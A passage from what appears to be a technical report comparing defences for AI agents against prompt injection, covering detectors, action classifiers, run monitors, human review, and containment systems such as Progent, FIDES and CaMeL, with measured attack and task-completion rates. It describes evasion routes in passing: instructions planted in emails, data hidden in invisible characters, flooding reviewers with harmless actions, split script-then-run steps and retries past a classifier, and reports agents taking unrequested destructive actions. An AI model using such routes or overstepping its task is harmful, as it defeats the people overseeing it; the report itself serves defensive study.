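Developers can change this behaviour through training. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained GPT-3.5 to prioritise system instructions over those of developers and users. The model obeyed the higher-ranking instructions more often, but still broke the ranking when the format of the text changed. Software can also prompt the model to be suspicious. Claude Code's probe, for example, attaches a warning to a doubtful tool result, with an instruction to return to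 the user's request.

It is hard to tell how often a model recognises an attack, because attacks also fail for other reasons. Chennabasappa and colleagues used recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models, in which 17.6% of attacks succeeded with no guardrail. The same models completed only 47.7% of their ordinary tasks, so they probably attempted some of the failed attacks but couldn't complete them. A more capable model could complete such attacks unless it also got better at recognising them. Anthropic's newest models apparently have got better at this, given the attack success rate of 0.09% in the Trajectory Labs test. In that test, attack success also differed between tools that returned text and browser tasks that used screenshots, so a rate measured on one may not apply to the other.

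The bookkeeper's agent also has to take the amount and due date from the supplier's email while ignoring the new account number. Even if a label marked the whole message as coming from an outsider, the agent would still have to decide which details to use.

### Pattern rules on proposed actions

A pattern rule checks the text of a proposed command or piece of code against a list of patterns. It returns a match or no match, so the owner sets the threshold by writing broader or narrower patterns. A rule that blocks `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it, will stop an agent from deleting a folder of packages that it can download again, but will miss the same command in encoded form. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) includes both cases in a test set of 125 coding actions.

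CodeShield, LlamaFirewall's rule-based scanner for insecure code, does a quick scan in about 60 milliseconds and sends roughly one input in ten to a deeper scan, which takes about 300 milliseconds. In a test on 50 hand-labelled pieces of model-written code in each of several languages, it missed 21% of the insecure code, and 96% of its alarms were correct. The 96% depends on how much of the test code was insecure. If half of it was, the false alarm rate was about 3.3%. At that rate, only about one alarm in five would be correct on a project where one piece of code in a hundred is insecure.

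Rules also fail when a harmless-looking command runs a harmful script, and when an action is dangerous only in context, such as deleting a branch the user still needs.

### Judges that read the action

Judges can consider context. Anthropic instructs Claude Code's classifier to compare each action with more than twenty block rules, look for a listed exception, and then decide whether the user authorised the action. The rules cover leaking or destroying data, weakening security, running untrusted code, and bypassing review. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to assess the script. The wording of the prompt partly sets the threshold, since the prompts for the classifier's two stages differ only in their final instruction.

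A judge's accuracy also depends on which parts of the run it receives. When Anthropic added the agent's own messages and the tool results, its classifier did worse on overeager actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. As a compromise, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier therefore cannot tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

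The 17% miss rate on real overeager actions came from cases that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. Those cases exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those. In a later exercise, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the repository it was protecting, and its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks that Anthropic had never received, the classifier with this extra information caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

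BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much less favourable test. The testers wrote 128 requests for four server-administration tasks, such as cleaning up branches and cancelling jobs. They varied how specific each request was, how much the action could affect, and how risky it was. Claude Code produced 253 actions, missed 81.0% of those it should have blocked, and blocked 19.8% of the rest. The published counts imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier, because Claude Code lets some actions, such as file edits inside the project, run without a check. The classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that did reach it.

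Much of the difference from Anthropic's 17% probably comes from the requests, which the testers deliberately made ambiguous. Another language model, with some human checking, labelled which actions were dangerous, and such labels are open to dispute. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, one rated 87 of the 125 actions safe and another rated only 45 safe. The test is still a good reason not to apply the 17% to vague instructions or to actions that skip the classifier.

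The wording of a judge's prompt can greatly change its results. Fomin asked one model in four ways whether a text contained an attack, and it caught 11% to 93% of planted instructions, depending on the wording. The wording that caught the most also flagged 91.1% of harmless BIPIA emails. Liu gave two small general-purpose models the user's request along with each tool result. At a false alarm rate of 1%, they missed 22% to 46% of attacks on the agent benchmarks, more than the best dedicated classifiers.

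### Monitors of the whole run

A judge that checks actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up from permitted steps. Chu identifies this pattern as characteristic of attacks on agents. For example, an agent might open a customer list, compress it, and copy it to a folder that outsiders can read, and no single step would look wrong. A run monitor checks the history so far for departures from the user's goal.

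AlignmentCheck, LlamaFirewall's experimental run monitor, uses a large language model to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's request. On Meta's own benchmark, it caught more than 80% of hijacked runs, with false alarms on fewer than 4% of harmless ones. On the recorded AgentDojo runs, it reduced attack success from 17.6% to 2.9%, while PromptGuard 2 reduced it to 7.5% and the two together to 1.75%. AlignmentCheck also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 47.7% to 43.1%, stopping about one in ten tasks that would otherwise have succeeded. PromptGuard 2 stopped fewer than one in fifty. All the attacks used the same template, so the test provides little evidence about subtler ones.

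AlignmentCheck reads the agent's reasoning, which Anthropic withholds from its classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that withholding it has a drawback, because reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind actions that look harmless. It regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary.

A monitor that checks only one run can still miss an attack carried over from an earlier run through the agent's memory. Chu's survey of 116 papers found no benchmark for attacks that accumulate across sessions, so nobody has a good estimate of how often monitors miss them.

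### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so even a detector with a 1% false alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose that 1 document in 10,000 is hostile, and that a detector catches 90% of hostile documents and flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million documents, 100 are hostile and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless documents. That makes about 111 false alarms for each true one, so less than 1% of alarms are correct.

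In general, if p is the share of documents that are hostile, d the share of those that the detector catches, and a its false alarm rate, then

Share of alarms that are correct = p × d / ( p × d + (1 − p) × a )

When p is very small, a must be very small too. For half of the alarms in the example to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one harmless document in 11,000. Published tests are too small to establish a rate that low. The 22-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,872 harmless tool results in Liu's two agent benchmarks. If we treat those results as independent, the true rate could still be about 0.16%, some eighteen times the required rate. To establish the required rate, an evaluator would need more than 30,000 harmless results with no alarms.

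False alarms also accumulate within a task. If an agent reads 50 harmless documents and the detector has a 1% chance of flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

The owner can improve these odds without a better detector by scanning only text that strangers could have written. If all 100 hostile documents are among 100,000 emails from outside the company, scanning only those emails produces 999 false alarms instead of 9,999, or 11 for each true one. Running a second check on whatever the first one flags, as Claude Code's classifier does, also reduces false alarms, but it misses more hostile documents.

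### Blocking, asking and logging

An alarm reduces the expected loss only if something acts on it. Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 attacks, so its miss rate is 10% whatever happens after an alarm. If the software blocks everything flagged, it stops all 90. If a person decides instead, and refuses 13.6% of dangerous requests as Anthropic's testers did, about 12 attacks fail. If the software only writes the alarms to a log that nobody reads in time, it stops none.

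The testers in that experiment saw an ordinary permission prompt with no warning, and people may well pay more attention to a rare, explicit alarm. But alarms are not rare in the base-rate example. At two minutes each, a reviewer would need about 336 hours to go through the 10,089 alarms and find 90 attacks.

Blocking works without a reviewer, but every false alarm interrupts the agent's work. The harm depends on what the agent can do next. In Liu's set-up, dropping a harmless tool result means the user loses the whole task. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the software gives the agent the reason and instructs it to find a safer way, so a false alarm often leads to just one extra attempt.

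Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get through. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous attempts and each attempt were independent, an agent that tried three routes to the same harm would get at least one past the classifier 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier that blocks one route for lack of consent will tend to block the next. To limit the problem, Anthropic hands control to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, the program ends instead.

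Some alarms lead only to a warning. When one Claude Code agent delegates work to another, the classifier reviews the second agent's full history before the results come back. If it finds something suspicious, the software still delivers the results, with a warning attached, and the first agent's model decides what to do with them.

Timing matters for every response. An alarm can prevent a loss only if

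Detection time + response time < time to harm

Winn Schwartau's *Time Based Security* (1999) sets out a method for assessing computer defences, based on the condition that a protection must hold for longer than it takes to detect an attack and react. If a fraudulent transfer settles after an hour and a detector takes one second to flag it, a reviewer can stop it by answering within 40 minutes but not after two hours.

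A gate that holds each call until its check ends meets the condition automatically, since the harm cannot begin before then. This delays every call, slightly for a classifier that takes a tenth of a second and longer for a run monitor built on a large model. A monitor that works alongside the agent avoids the delay but has to finish before the harmful call does. The AgentDojo test of LlamaFirewall counted an attack as stopped if a scanner raised an alarm at any point in the run, so even an alarm after the money had left would have counted as a success.

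Logging can prevent harm that is slow enough for someone to read the log and intervene. If the bank holds every transfer for 24 hours, someone who reads the log each morning can cancel the fraudulent ones. Reading the log later can't undo a data leak, because the harm is complete once the data arrives, but it can help the owner block the next attempt.

### How well people review agents' requests

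Many developers send doubtful actions to a person for review, but the evidence on how well people catch the dangerous ones is mostly discouraging. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Adding them as a layer behind the classifier would have caught about another 0.6% of all dangerous commands.

Anthropic also used a language model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Despite the classifier's lower rate, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes sense if a careful reviewer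 does much better than an average one.

People have reasons to stop paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to do their own work while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. Agents can also propose actions faster than anyone can assess them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers then come to trust the system too much, approve by reflex, and eventually lose the skills needed to notice mistakes. This can go on for a long time before any visible failure.

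Turan used a simulation to test whether sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make an agent less safe. In one version, the reviewer judged the first 25 requests perfectly, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request until reliability reached 20%. When the software sent all 125 actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, because the reviewer was less tired when judging them.

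An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. When the policy asked about 88% of routine actions, the malicious action passed 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. When the policy asked about 26%, the malicious action did not pass until the attacker had added about 100 harmless ones.

These results follow from the fatigue curve that Turan assumed, and no human reviewers took part. Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption that people get worse over a session, but not the assumption that they start out reliable. Its testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early on, which is below the lowest rate for Turan's simulated reviewer. Asking such testers fewer questions would bring their catch rate back to about 17% at best.

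Permission prompts might achieve more if they were more informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt lacked information that users needed. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine and doesn't show what the script will do to the user's files. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of requests for individual permissions. Some of the rejected plans were surely turned down more for taste than for safety, but the difference suggests that people read a request when it describes what the agent intends to do.

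## Containment: what it makes impossible and what it leaves possible

When a reviewer approves `python3 setup.py` without reading the script, the script can do whatever the agent's account can do. Containment reduces what the script can do. An owner can limit the whole agent, each tool call, or how data moves from one call to the next. Even a limit that works leaves every permitted action open, and it often prevents the agent from doing some legitimate work.

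### Sandboxes and network limits

When the agent's code runs in a sandbox, such as a virtual machine, the owner chooses which files the code can open, and the sandbox blocks access to the rest. Network limits similarly restrict which servers the code can connect to. If a planted instruction makes the agent write a program that uploads the customer database to a stranger's server, the program can still run, but the network limits block the connection.

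How much usefulness an agent loses to containment depends on how much of the outside world its task requires. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assess possible designs for ten applications, including an agent that answers questions about company data by writing database queries and Python code. They judge that running the Python code in a sandbox would not make this agent less useful. They expect a coding agent to lose much more if its sandbox admits only trusted documentation and packages. The data agent can still leak confidential figures through the tables and charts it has to return to whoever asked.

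A sandbox also limits only what runs inside it. Fokou (2026), in *Parallax*, notes that many products isolate the code a model writes but leave the agent free to request file deletions or configuration changes through its tools. In Fokou's system, the model's process has no direct access to files or the network and cannot run tools. It can only send requests to a separate program, which checks each one before carrying it out.

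### Narrow credentials and spending caps

The bank, mailbox or database that an agent logs into enforces the limits of the agent's credentials. An agent whose login can only read a calendar cannot delete an appointment, whatever command its model generates.

One of the ten applications is a booking assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would give it the same access as its user, so that a malicious user cannot learn a colleague's schedule through it. They expect this limit not to make the assistant less useful. But a hotel could still plant an instruction in its own description telling the assistant to book the most expensive suite, and the limit would not block the booking because the user is allowed to book suites. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also suggest showing the assistant only the free slots in a calendar, not event descriptions, which removes one place where a stranger could plant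 text.

A spending cap handles the expensive suite better, because it limits the amount whatever the reason for the booking. If a bank refuses any spending above $500 a day in total, a hijacked agent can lose at most $500 a day through that account, but a thief who goes unnoticed for a week can still take $3,500. The cap doesn't control who receives the money or prevent harm that doesn't involve a payment.

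### Permission rules on tool calls

A bank can cap payments, but it doesn't know what the user asked the agent to do. Permission rules can be specific to the task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a rule as the name of a tool, conditions on the call's arguments, and a decision to allow or forbid the call. For example, a rule can require an exact recipient or set a maximum amount. The software applies forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it tells the agent why, so that the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

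Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes them from the user's words before the agent reads any outside content. Suppose a user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's email "TODOs for the week" requires. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy-writing model then proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack, which need approval because they expand what the agent may do. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that name, and the software applies this change at once. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. No rule allows sending email, so the software blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

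A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether each update to the rules would allow any call that the old rules did not. Progent therefore guarantees that an agent's permissions can only shrink until somebody approves an expansion.

With GPT-4o as the agent's model, 39.9% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% succeeded with it. On ASB, another benchmark of planted instructions, the attack success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. However, these attack success rates do not measure the guarantee, because the evaluation software imitated a careless user by approving every expansion. An attack could therefore fail only if the policy-writing model didn't request the permissions the attack needed. That is partly a judgement about hostile text,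 which makes it a form of detection. A run that froze the initial rules, which no attacker could have influenced, is better evidence for containment. The attack success rate in that run was 2.5%. It was zero when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few requests to read.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile tool results may loosen those rules through updates. The solver would flag such a change but cannot determine whether it is legitimate, so that decision is left to whoever approves the update.

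*INFUSE* (2026) re-tested Progent's rules, with much less favourable results. It adapted them to a coding agent that writes free-form shell commands instead of calling tools with named arguments. The adapted version split each command into parts and checked them against a list derived from the user's task. On three of the four models with measurements, the agent completed 64–75% fewer tasks, and security did not measurably improve. The paper limits this finding to its own adaptation. However, many coding agents work mainly through shell commands, for which a rule such as "send only to Alice" has no simple equivalent.

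### Tracking where data may flow

Progent's rules check what a call contains but not where the contents came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that attaches two labels to each piece of data. One records whether the data came from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources, so text made from a trusted and an untrusted document is untrusted, and only people who may read both documents may read it.

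Before each call, fixed code checks the labels against a policy. A typical policy has two rules:

- A consequential call may run only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it.
- Data may go only to recipients who are all permitted to read it.

An ordinary agent would soon get stuck under the first rule, because everything it decides after reading a stranger's email counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0`. The planner can pass that name to another tool without reading the text. If the text needs summarising, a quarantined model with no tools reads it and puts the summary in another variable.

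Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the text. Suppose the user wants a calendar event created if any of three emails asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and reveal only that answer to the planner. A stranger who wrote one of the emails can make the answer wrong but cannot fit an instruction into it. The answer is still untrusted, so the policy has to make an exception for it.

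On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent using GPT-4o. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when the policy checks were off and none when they were on. Costa and colleagues had applied the label "untrusted" to every field that the benchmark's attacks used. The zero therefore shows that the software enforced the labels, but it is little evidence of whether an owner would have labelled the right fields. It also excludes some cases that AgentDojo scored as successes, including actions that the policy permits and attacks that altered a text without changing where it went.

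The formal guarantee for confidential data covers only direct flows. An outsider who can see which tools the agent calls and in what order may still infer something about the data. A trusted decision can also be a bad one. In one banking task, the user wanted the password changed if any transaction looked suspicious. The agent could see amounts and dates but not the hidden descriptions. It treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password without violating any rule.

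### Separating the planner from what it reads

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, has the model plan the whole task before it reads any outside data. The model writes this plan as a short program, which an interpreter, a piece of ordinary software, then runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this pattern "code-then-execute".

Suppose that a user asks for a summary of the week's emails about a project, sent to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the newest message in the mailbox to an attacker. The planner sees only the user's request and writes something like this:

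```
mail = read_emails(topic="Project X", days=7)
text = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", mail)
send_email(to="manager@company.example", body=text)
```

1. The interpreter runs the first line and stores the emails, including the attacker's.
2. The quarantined model reads them. It may obey the planted instruction, but it has no tools, so it can only return text.
3. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks that the data in `text` may go to the manager. The rules for this check come from the user's request alone.
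4. The summary goes to the manager. No line of the program sends anything to the attacker, and nothing in the emails can add one.

The attacker can still change the summary. It might omit a missed deadline, or include a line asking the manager to approve a payment.

The bookkeeper's invoice is a harder case, because paying it is part of the plan. The program would have to take an account number from the email and pass it to the payment tool. To stop the fraud, the data rules would have to accept account numbers only from the stored supplier list, but then the agent could not pay an honest supplier that had just changed banks.

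*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL and several other defences with a recent model. On cases selected from existing benchmarks, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so those cases could not show any benefit from containment. On newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.5% succeeded with CaMeL, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks with CaMeL. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests there were about 40 cases. If so, one attack got past CaMeL and three got past PromptArmor, which is too small a difference to rank them on security. The difference in completed tasks is far too large to be due to chance.

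*INFUSE* also tested a gate based on CaMeL's central idea, which is to take data rules only from the user's request and then keep them fixed. The gate left attack success about the same. It lacked CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model, so the result is stronger evidence of how hard it is to add the idea to a shell agent than of how well CaMeL itself works.

### What containment costs in lost tasks

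| Defence and test | Attacks that succeed, without and with it | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% and 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% and 3.9% | About the same |
| FIDES, AgentDojo | 152 attacks and none | 84% and 50% |
| CaMeL, newly generated cases | 17.5% and 2.5% | 27.5% with CaMeL |
| Progent's rules adapted to shell commands | No measurable improvement | 64–75% fewer on three of four models |
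| CaMeL-style gate on shell commands | About the same | A smaller loss than with Progent's rules |

The FIDES percentages are averages across AgentDojo's four environments. FIDES with GPT-4o completes about two-fifths fewer tasks than an agent with no defence. The gap is smaller under attack, when the undefended agent completes 72% of tasks and FIDES about 50%. Costa and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent. The basic agent has the same policy checks but no variables to hide text in, and it completes 42% of tasks.

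Some of this drop in task completion comes from the model. With its policy checks off, FIDES completed only 61% of tasks, largely because GPT-4o did not use the variables and the quarantined model consistently. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES without checks came within 6.3% of the basic agent. Better models should therefore reduce this part of the drop, although CaMeL's low completion rate with a recent model is a reason for doubt.

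The rest of the lost usefulness comes from the tasks themselves. In AgentDojo, about 44% of banking tasks, 43% of Slack tasks and 5% of office tasks have a right next step that depends on what the agent reads. If a user tells the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, a system that stops untrusted text from determining the agent's actions has to refuse. An owner can estimate this loss before installing such a system by counting how many of the agent's usual tasks have this form.

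### Permitted actions, wide rules and faulty boundaries

The designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Their case studies also set out what an attacker could still do. The paper argues for these designs but does not measure attack rates.

| Design | What outside text cannot do | What it can still do |
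|---|---|---|
| The model chooses from fixed actions and never sees the results | Reach the model | Very little, but the agent can't handle requests that nobody foresaw |
| The model fixes its plan before reading | Add a step to the plan | Change the contents of an email, and sometimes its recipients |
| A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Affect the handling of other documents | Get its own document misfiled or ranked too highly |
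| A quarantined model reads, and the planner sees only variables | Reach the model that has tools | Hide private data, or a new injection, in a drafted reply |
| Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Shape the answer directly | Distort the search or summary behind the answer |

The email assistant can do serious harm through a permitted action. Suppose the user asks it to reply to a message from an attacker. Hidden text in the message could make the assistant look up further private information and write it into the reply in invisible characters. The reply is the one the user requested and it goes to the right person, so even a vigilant user who reads it before it is sent may see nothing wrong.

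Whether an attacker can change a recipient depends on where the address comes from. If the user names the manager, the address is fixed. If the user writes "tell my regular collaborators I'm away", the assistant has to work out who they are, perhaps from how often people appear in recent meetings and emails. A stranger who sends enough invitations might then be counted as a collaborator and receive the message.

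Broad rules leave the same opening, but a larger one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that commits in advance to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. A rule that also fixed the destination folder would prevent this, but someone has to think of adding it. In Progent's Slack example, the rule fixes the recipient but allows any message.

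Finally, the boundary itself may be faulty. In Fokou's system, every check depends on one program, the engine, so an attacker who compromises it defeats them all. The engine also checks the command that runs a script but not the script itself, so a compromised agent could save a harmful script in one permitted step and run it in another. Testing also revealed simpler gaps in Fokou's first set of rules, which left password files and the system's own settings unprotected.

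### Testing with the agent already compromised

An ordinary attack test may never reach the containment boundary, because the model may refuse first. When Fokou gave harmful requests to agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, the models refused all of them with or without the safeguards, so the test provided no evidence about the safeguards. In a brief manual test, a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, deleted files without refusing.

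Fokou solved this by removing the model. A script sends harmful tool calls straight to the boundary, as a fully hijacked agent might, and records which ones run. It also sends harmless calls to count false alarms. The test gives the boundary's miss rate for the loss formula once every earlier layer has failed, but only for the calls it includes. Real attackers who get that far may send different ones.

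The default settings blocked 277 of 280 harmful calls (98.9%) and none of 50 harmless ones. With so few harmless calls, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 6%. The strictest settings blocked every harmful call, but also 36% of the harmless ones. These figures probably overstate the system's performance, and a fair estimate would need new cases, because Fokou wrote the test cases, used testing to find gaps in the rules, and reported the results after closing them.

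Only 43 of the 280 blocks were containment, in which a fixed policy rule stopped the call. Pattern rules and a classifier blocked 163, a language-model judge blocked 73, and a simulated human blocked one. The architecture ensures that the agent can't avoid the check, but in most cases the check works only if it recognises the call as harmful. Three calls got through the default settings, all because the judge mistook them for harmless. One of them sent data to a plausible-looking web address.

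To measure containment, an evaluator should switch off every component that judges content and run the same calls again. The test should also include sequences of calls, such as ten payments each below a cap, or a script that the agent saves and then runs.

The same kind of test can show how much containment reduces losses from successful attacks. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 hijacked tasks against the bookkeeper's agent. In 70 of them it tries to send $18,000 to a stranger, in 20 it emails a confidential price list to outsiders at a cost of $5,000, and in 10 it pays a listed supplier $2,000 that nobody owes. The owner can install a list of permitted payees, a cap of $500 on each task's total payments, or both. We assume attackers reduce their demands to fit the cap.

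| Containment | Attacks that succeed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $1,380,000 |
| Payee list | 30 | $120,000 |
| Cap | 100 | $140,000 |
| Both | 30 | $105,000 |

The payee list is far better than the cap at lowering the attack success rate, but the two are nearly equal at reducing loss. With both in place, leaked price lists make up $100,000 of the remaining $105,000 loss, so the owner should next restrict where the agent can send email.

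The evaluator should record the loss in each case rather than multiply averages, because the most frequent attacks may also cause the largest losses. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, show the size of this error in a simulation with illustrative numbers. Multiplying the average frequency, severity and reach of harmful actions gives an expected loss of $838 per episode. The true average is higher, at $1,775, because an attack raises all three at once.

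### Whether detection and reversal can be enough for irreversible harm

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, also argue that for some harms there is no substitute for prevention. By prevention they mean making a class of action structurally impossible, which is the strictest form of containment. Their theorem is that when a harm is both irreversible and too large for the owner to accept, no amount of review or reversal can make the agent acceptable.

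The theorem has four premises:

1. Total harm is a sum of separate losses, each of which the defences reduce by a fixed proportion.
2. Review, reversal and limits on an action's reach all reduce recoverable harm, with diminishing returns.
3. Only prevention reduces irreversible harm. Each irreversible event also costs at least some minimum amount.
4. The owner judges the agent by its expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst episodes (here the worst 1%), under the worst of a finite set of attacker models.

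The conclusion follows quickly. Let p be the chance of an irreversible event in an episode, assumed to be below 1%, and let θ be its minimum cost. Let c be the share of such events that prevention makes impossible, and B the largest expected shortfall the owner will accept. The irreversible events alone contribute at least (1 − c) × p × θ / 0.01 to the average of the worst 1%, so the agent can be acceptable only if

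(1 − c) × p × θ / 0.01 ≤ B

This condition does not include review or reversal. With the paper's illustrative values of $50,000 for θ and $2,500 for B, an agent without prevention fails if irreversible events occur in more than one in 2,000 episodes. If they occur in one in 1,000, prevention must stop at least half of them.

The result depends almost entirely on the third premise, that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. This premise is reasonable for a monitor that raises an alarm after the money has left, but wrong for an action gate that holds each transfer until a check ends, since such a gate can stop an irreversible action as easily as any other. In the paper's own simulation, a reviewer blocks 90% of the harmful actions that reach review, and more review makes irreversible losses rarer.

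The premise also fits spending caps badly. The paper puts limits on an action's reach in the same category as reversal, so in the theorem they have no effect on irreversible harm. Yet a $500 cap reduces the loss from an irreversible $80,000 transfer. The theorem can accommodate the cap if we count it as prevention because it makes large transfers impossible. The conclusion then means only that an owner needs some form of containment when nothing else can act on the harm in time.

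Without the third premise, whether the impossibility holds depends on the numbers. In the simulation, review reduces irreversible losses to about 6.6 per 10,000 episodes, which is more than the 3.1 or so that the owner's limit allows at a typical cost of $80,000 each. A reviewer who missed half as many could come close to meeting the limit. Volume is a stronger argument for containment. At a million sessions a year, that rate means about 660 irreversible losses, and even a hundredfold improvement would leave six or seven.

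The fourth premise is a choice about which losses count. Many firms use a percentile instead, such as the loss that only 1% of episodes exceed. A disaster that happens in one episode in 2,000 may not affect that figure. In the simulation, increasing review and reversal together brings the percentile below $2,500, but the average of the worst 1% never falls that low. An owner who used the percentile would approve an agent that the theorem rules out.

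The premises also assume that prevention always works on the events it covers, but a real boundary can have gaps like those in Fokou's first set of rules. If the owner's tolerance is zero, a sandbox with any chance of failure doesn't meet it either, and the only safe course is not to give the agent the ability. If the tolerance is above zero, the owner has to compare the chance that the boundary has a gap with the chance that a detector misses an attack. A detector that misses one attack may catch the next, but once an attacker has found a gap in a boundary, the same attack will keep working until somebody closes the gap.

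Fokou's system can restore files that an agent overwrites or deletes, but it can't recall an email or undo a request to another company's service. Fokou recommends requiring human approval for these actions. If the approver does no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, most of these actions will still go through. A list of permitted recipients would block emails and requests to anyone else.

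## Experiments that show which layer stopped an attack

If a test sends the bookkeeper's agent 100 fraudulent invoices and the agent pays five, the attack success rate is 5%. That rate doesn't show whether the model refused the other 95 or proposed every payment and the payee list rejected them. If the model refused them, the test provides no evidence about the payee list, but if it proposed every payment, the list alone prevented 95 more losses. An experimenter can tell these cases apart by recording where each attack ends, or by running the same attacks with a layer switched on and off.

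### Recording where each attack ends

Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, recorded everything that passed between the model and the agent program, the software that assembles the model's input and carries out its tool calls. The records show whether the model refused or whether it complied and the program then blocked the action.

Han tested three agent programs (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code), each with five models from Chinese companies. Every attack arrived as a task from another agent with a valid login, and counted as successful if the attacker obtained fake secrets that Han had planted on the machine. Han ran each of three attacks 20 times on each of the 15 combinations of program and model, for a total of 900 runs.

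| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the task | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began the attack and then dropped it | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model complied and the program blocked the action | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The programs' restrictions, such as lists of permitted commands and limits on where the agent can write files, are mostly containment. They stopped 25% of the 325 attacks that reached them. This was only 9% of all 900 attacks because the models had already ended the other 575.

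The restrictions stopped 25% of the attacks that got past the models, which is 9% of all attacks. The 25% measures the layer, because the 9% would shrink if better models let fewer attacks through. It also gives the miss rate used in the loss formula, 74.8%. The models missed 36.1% of attacks, and multiplying the two miss rates gives the overall success rate of 27%.

The count of blocks is less certain than the count of successes. A language-model judge classified every run twice, and a person classified the 94 runs where its answers conflicted or were inconclusive. On 90 runs that people had also labelled, the judge was about 94% accurate and identified every successful attack. Han acknowledges that the boundary between an attack the model dropped and one the program blocked isn't strictly defined. Han also counts a run as blocked if the model reconsidered and gave up after the program had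 stopped it, so the model contributed to some of the blocks.

The three programs differed widely. The counts below follow from the percentages that Han reports for each program's 300 runs.

| Agent program | Model refused | Model dropped it, or program blocked it | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 208 | 56 | 36 |
| OpenClaw | 105 | 123 | 72 |
| Claude Code | 138 | 27 | 135 |

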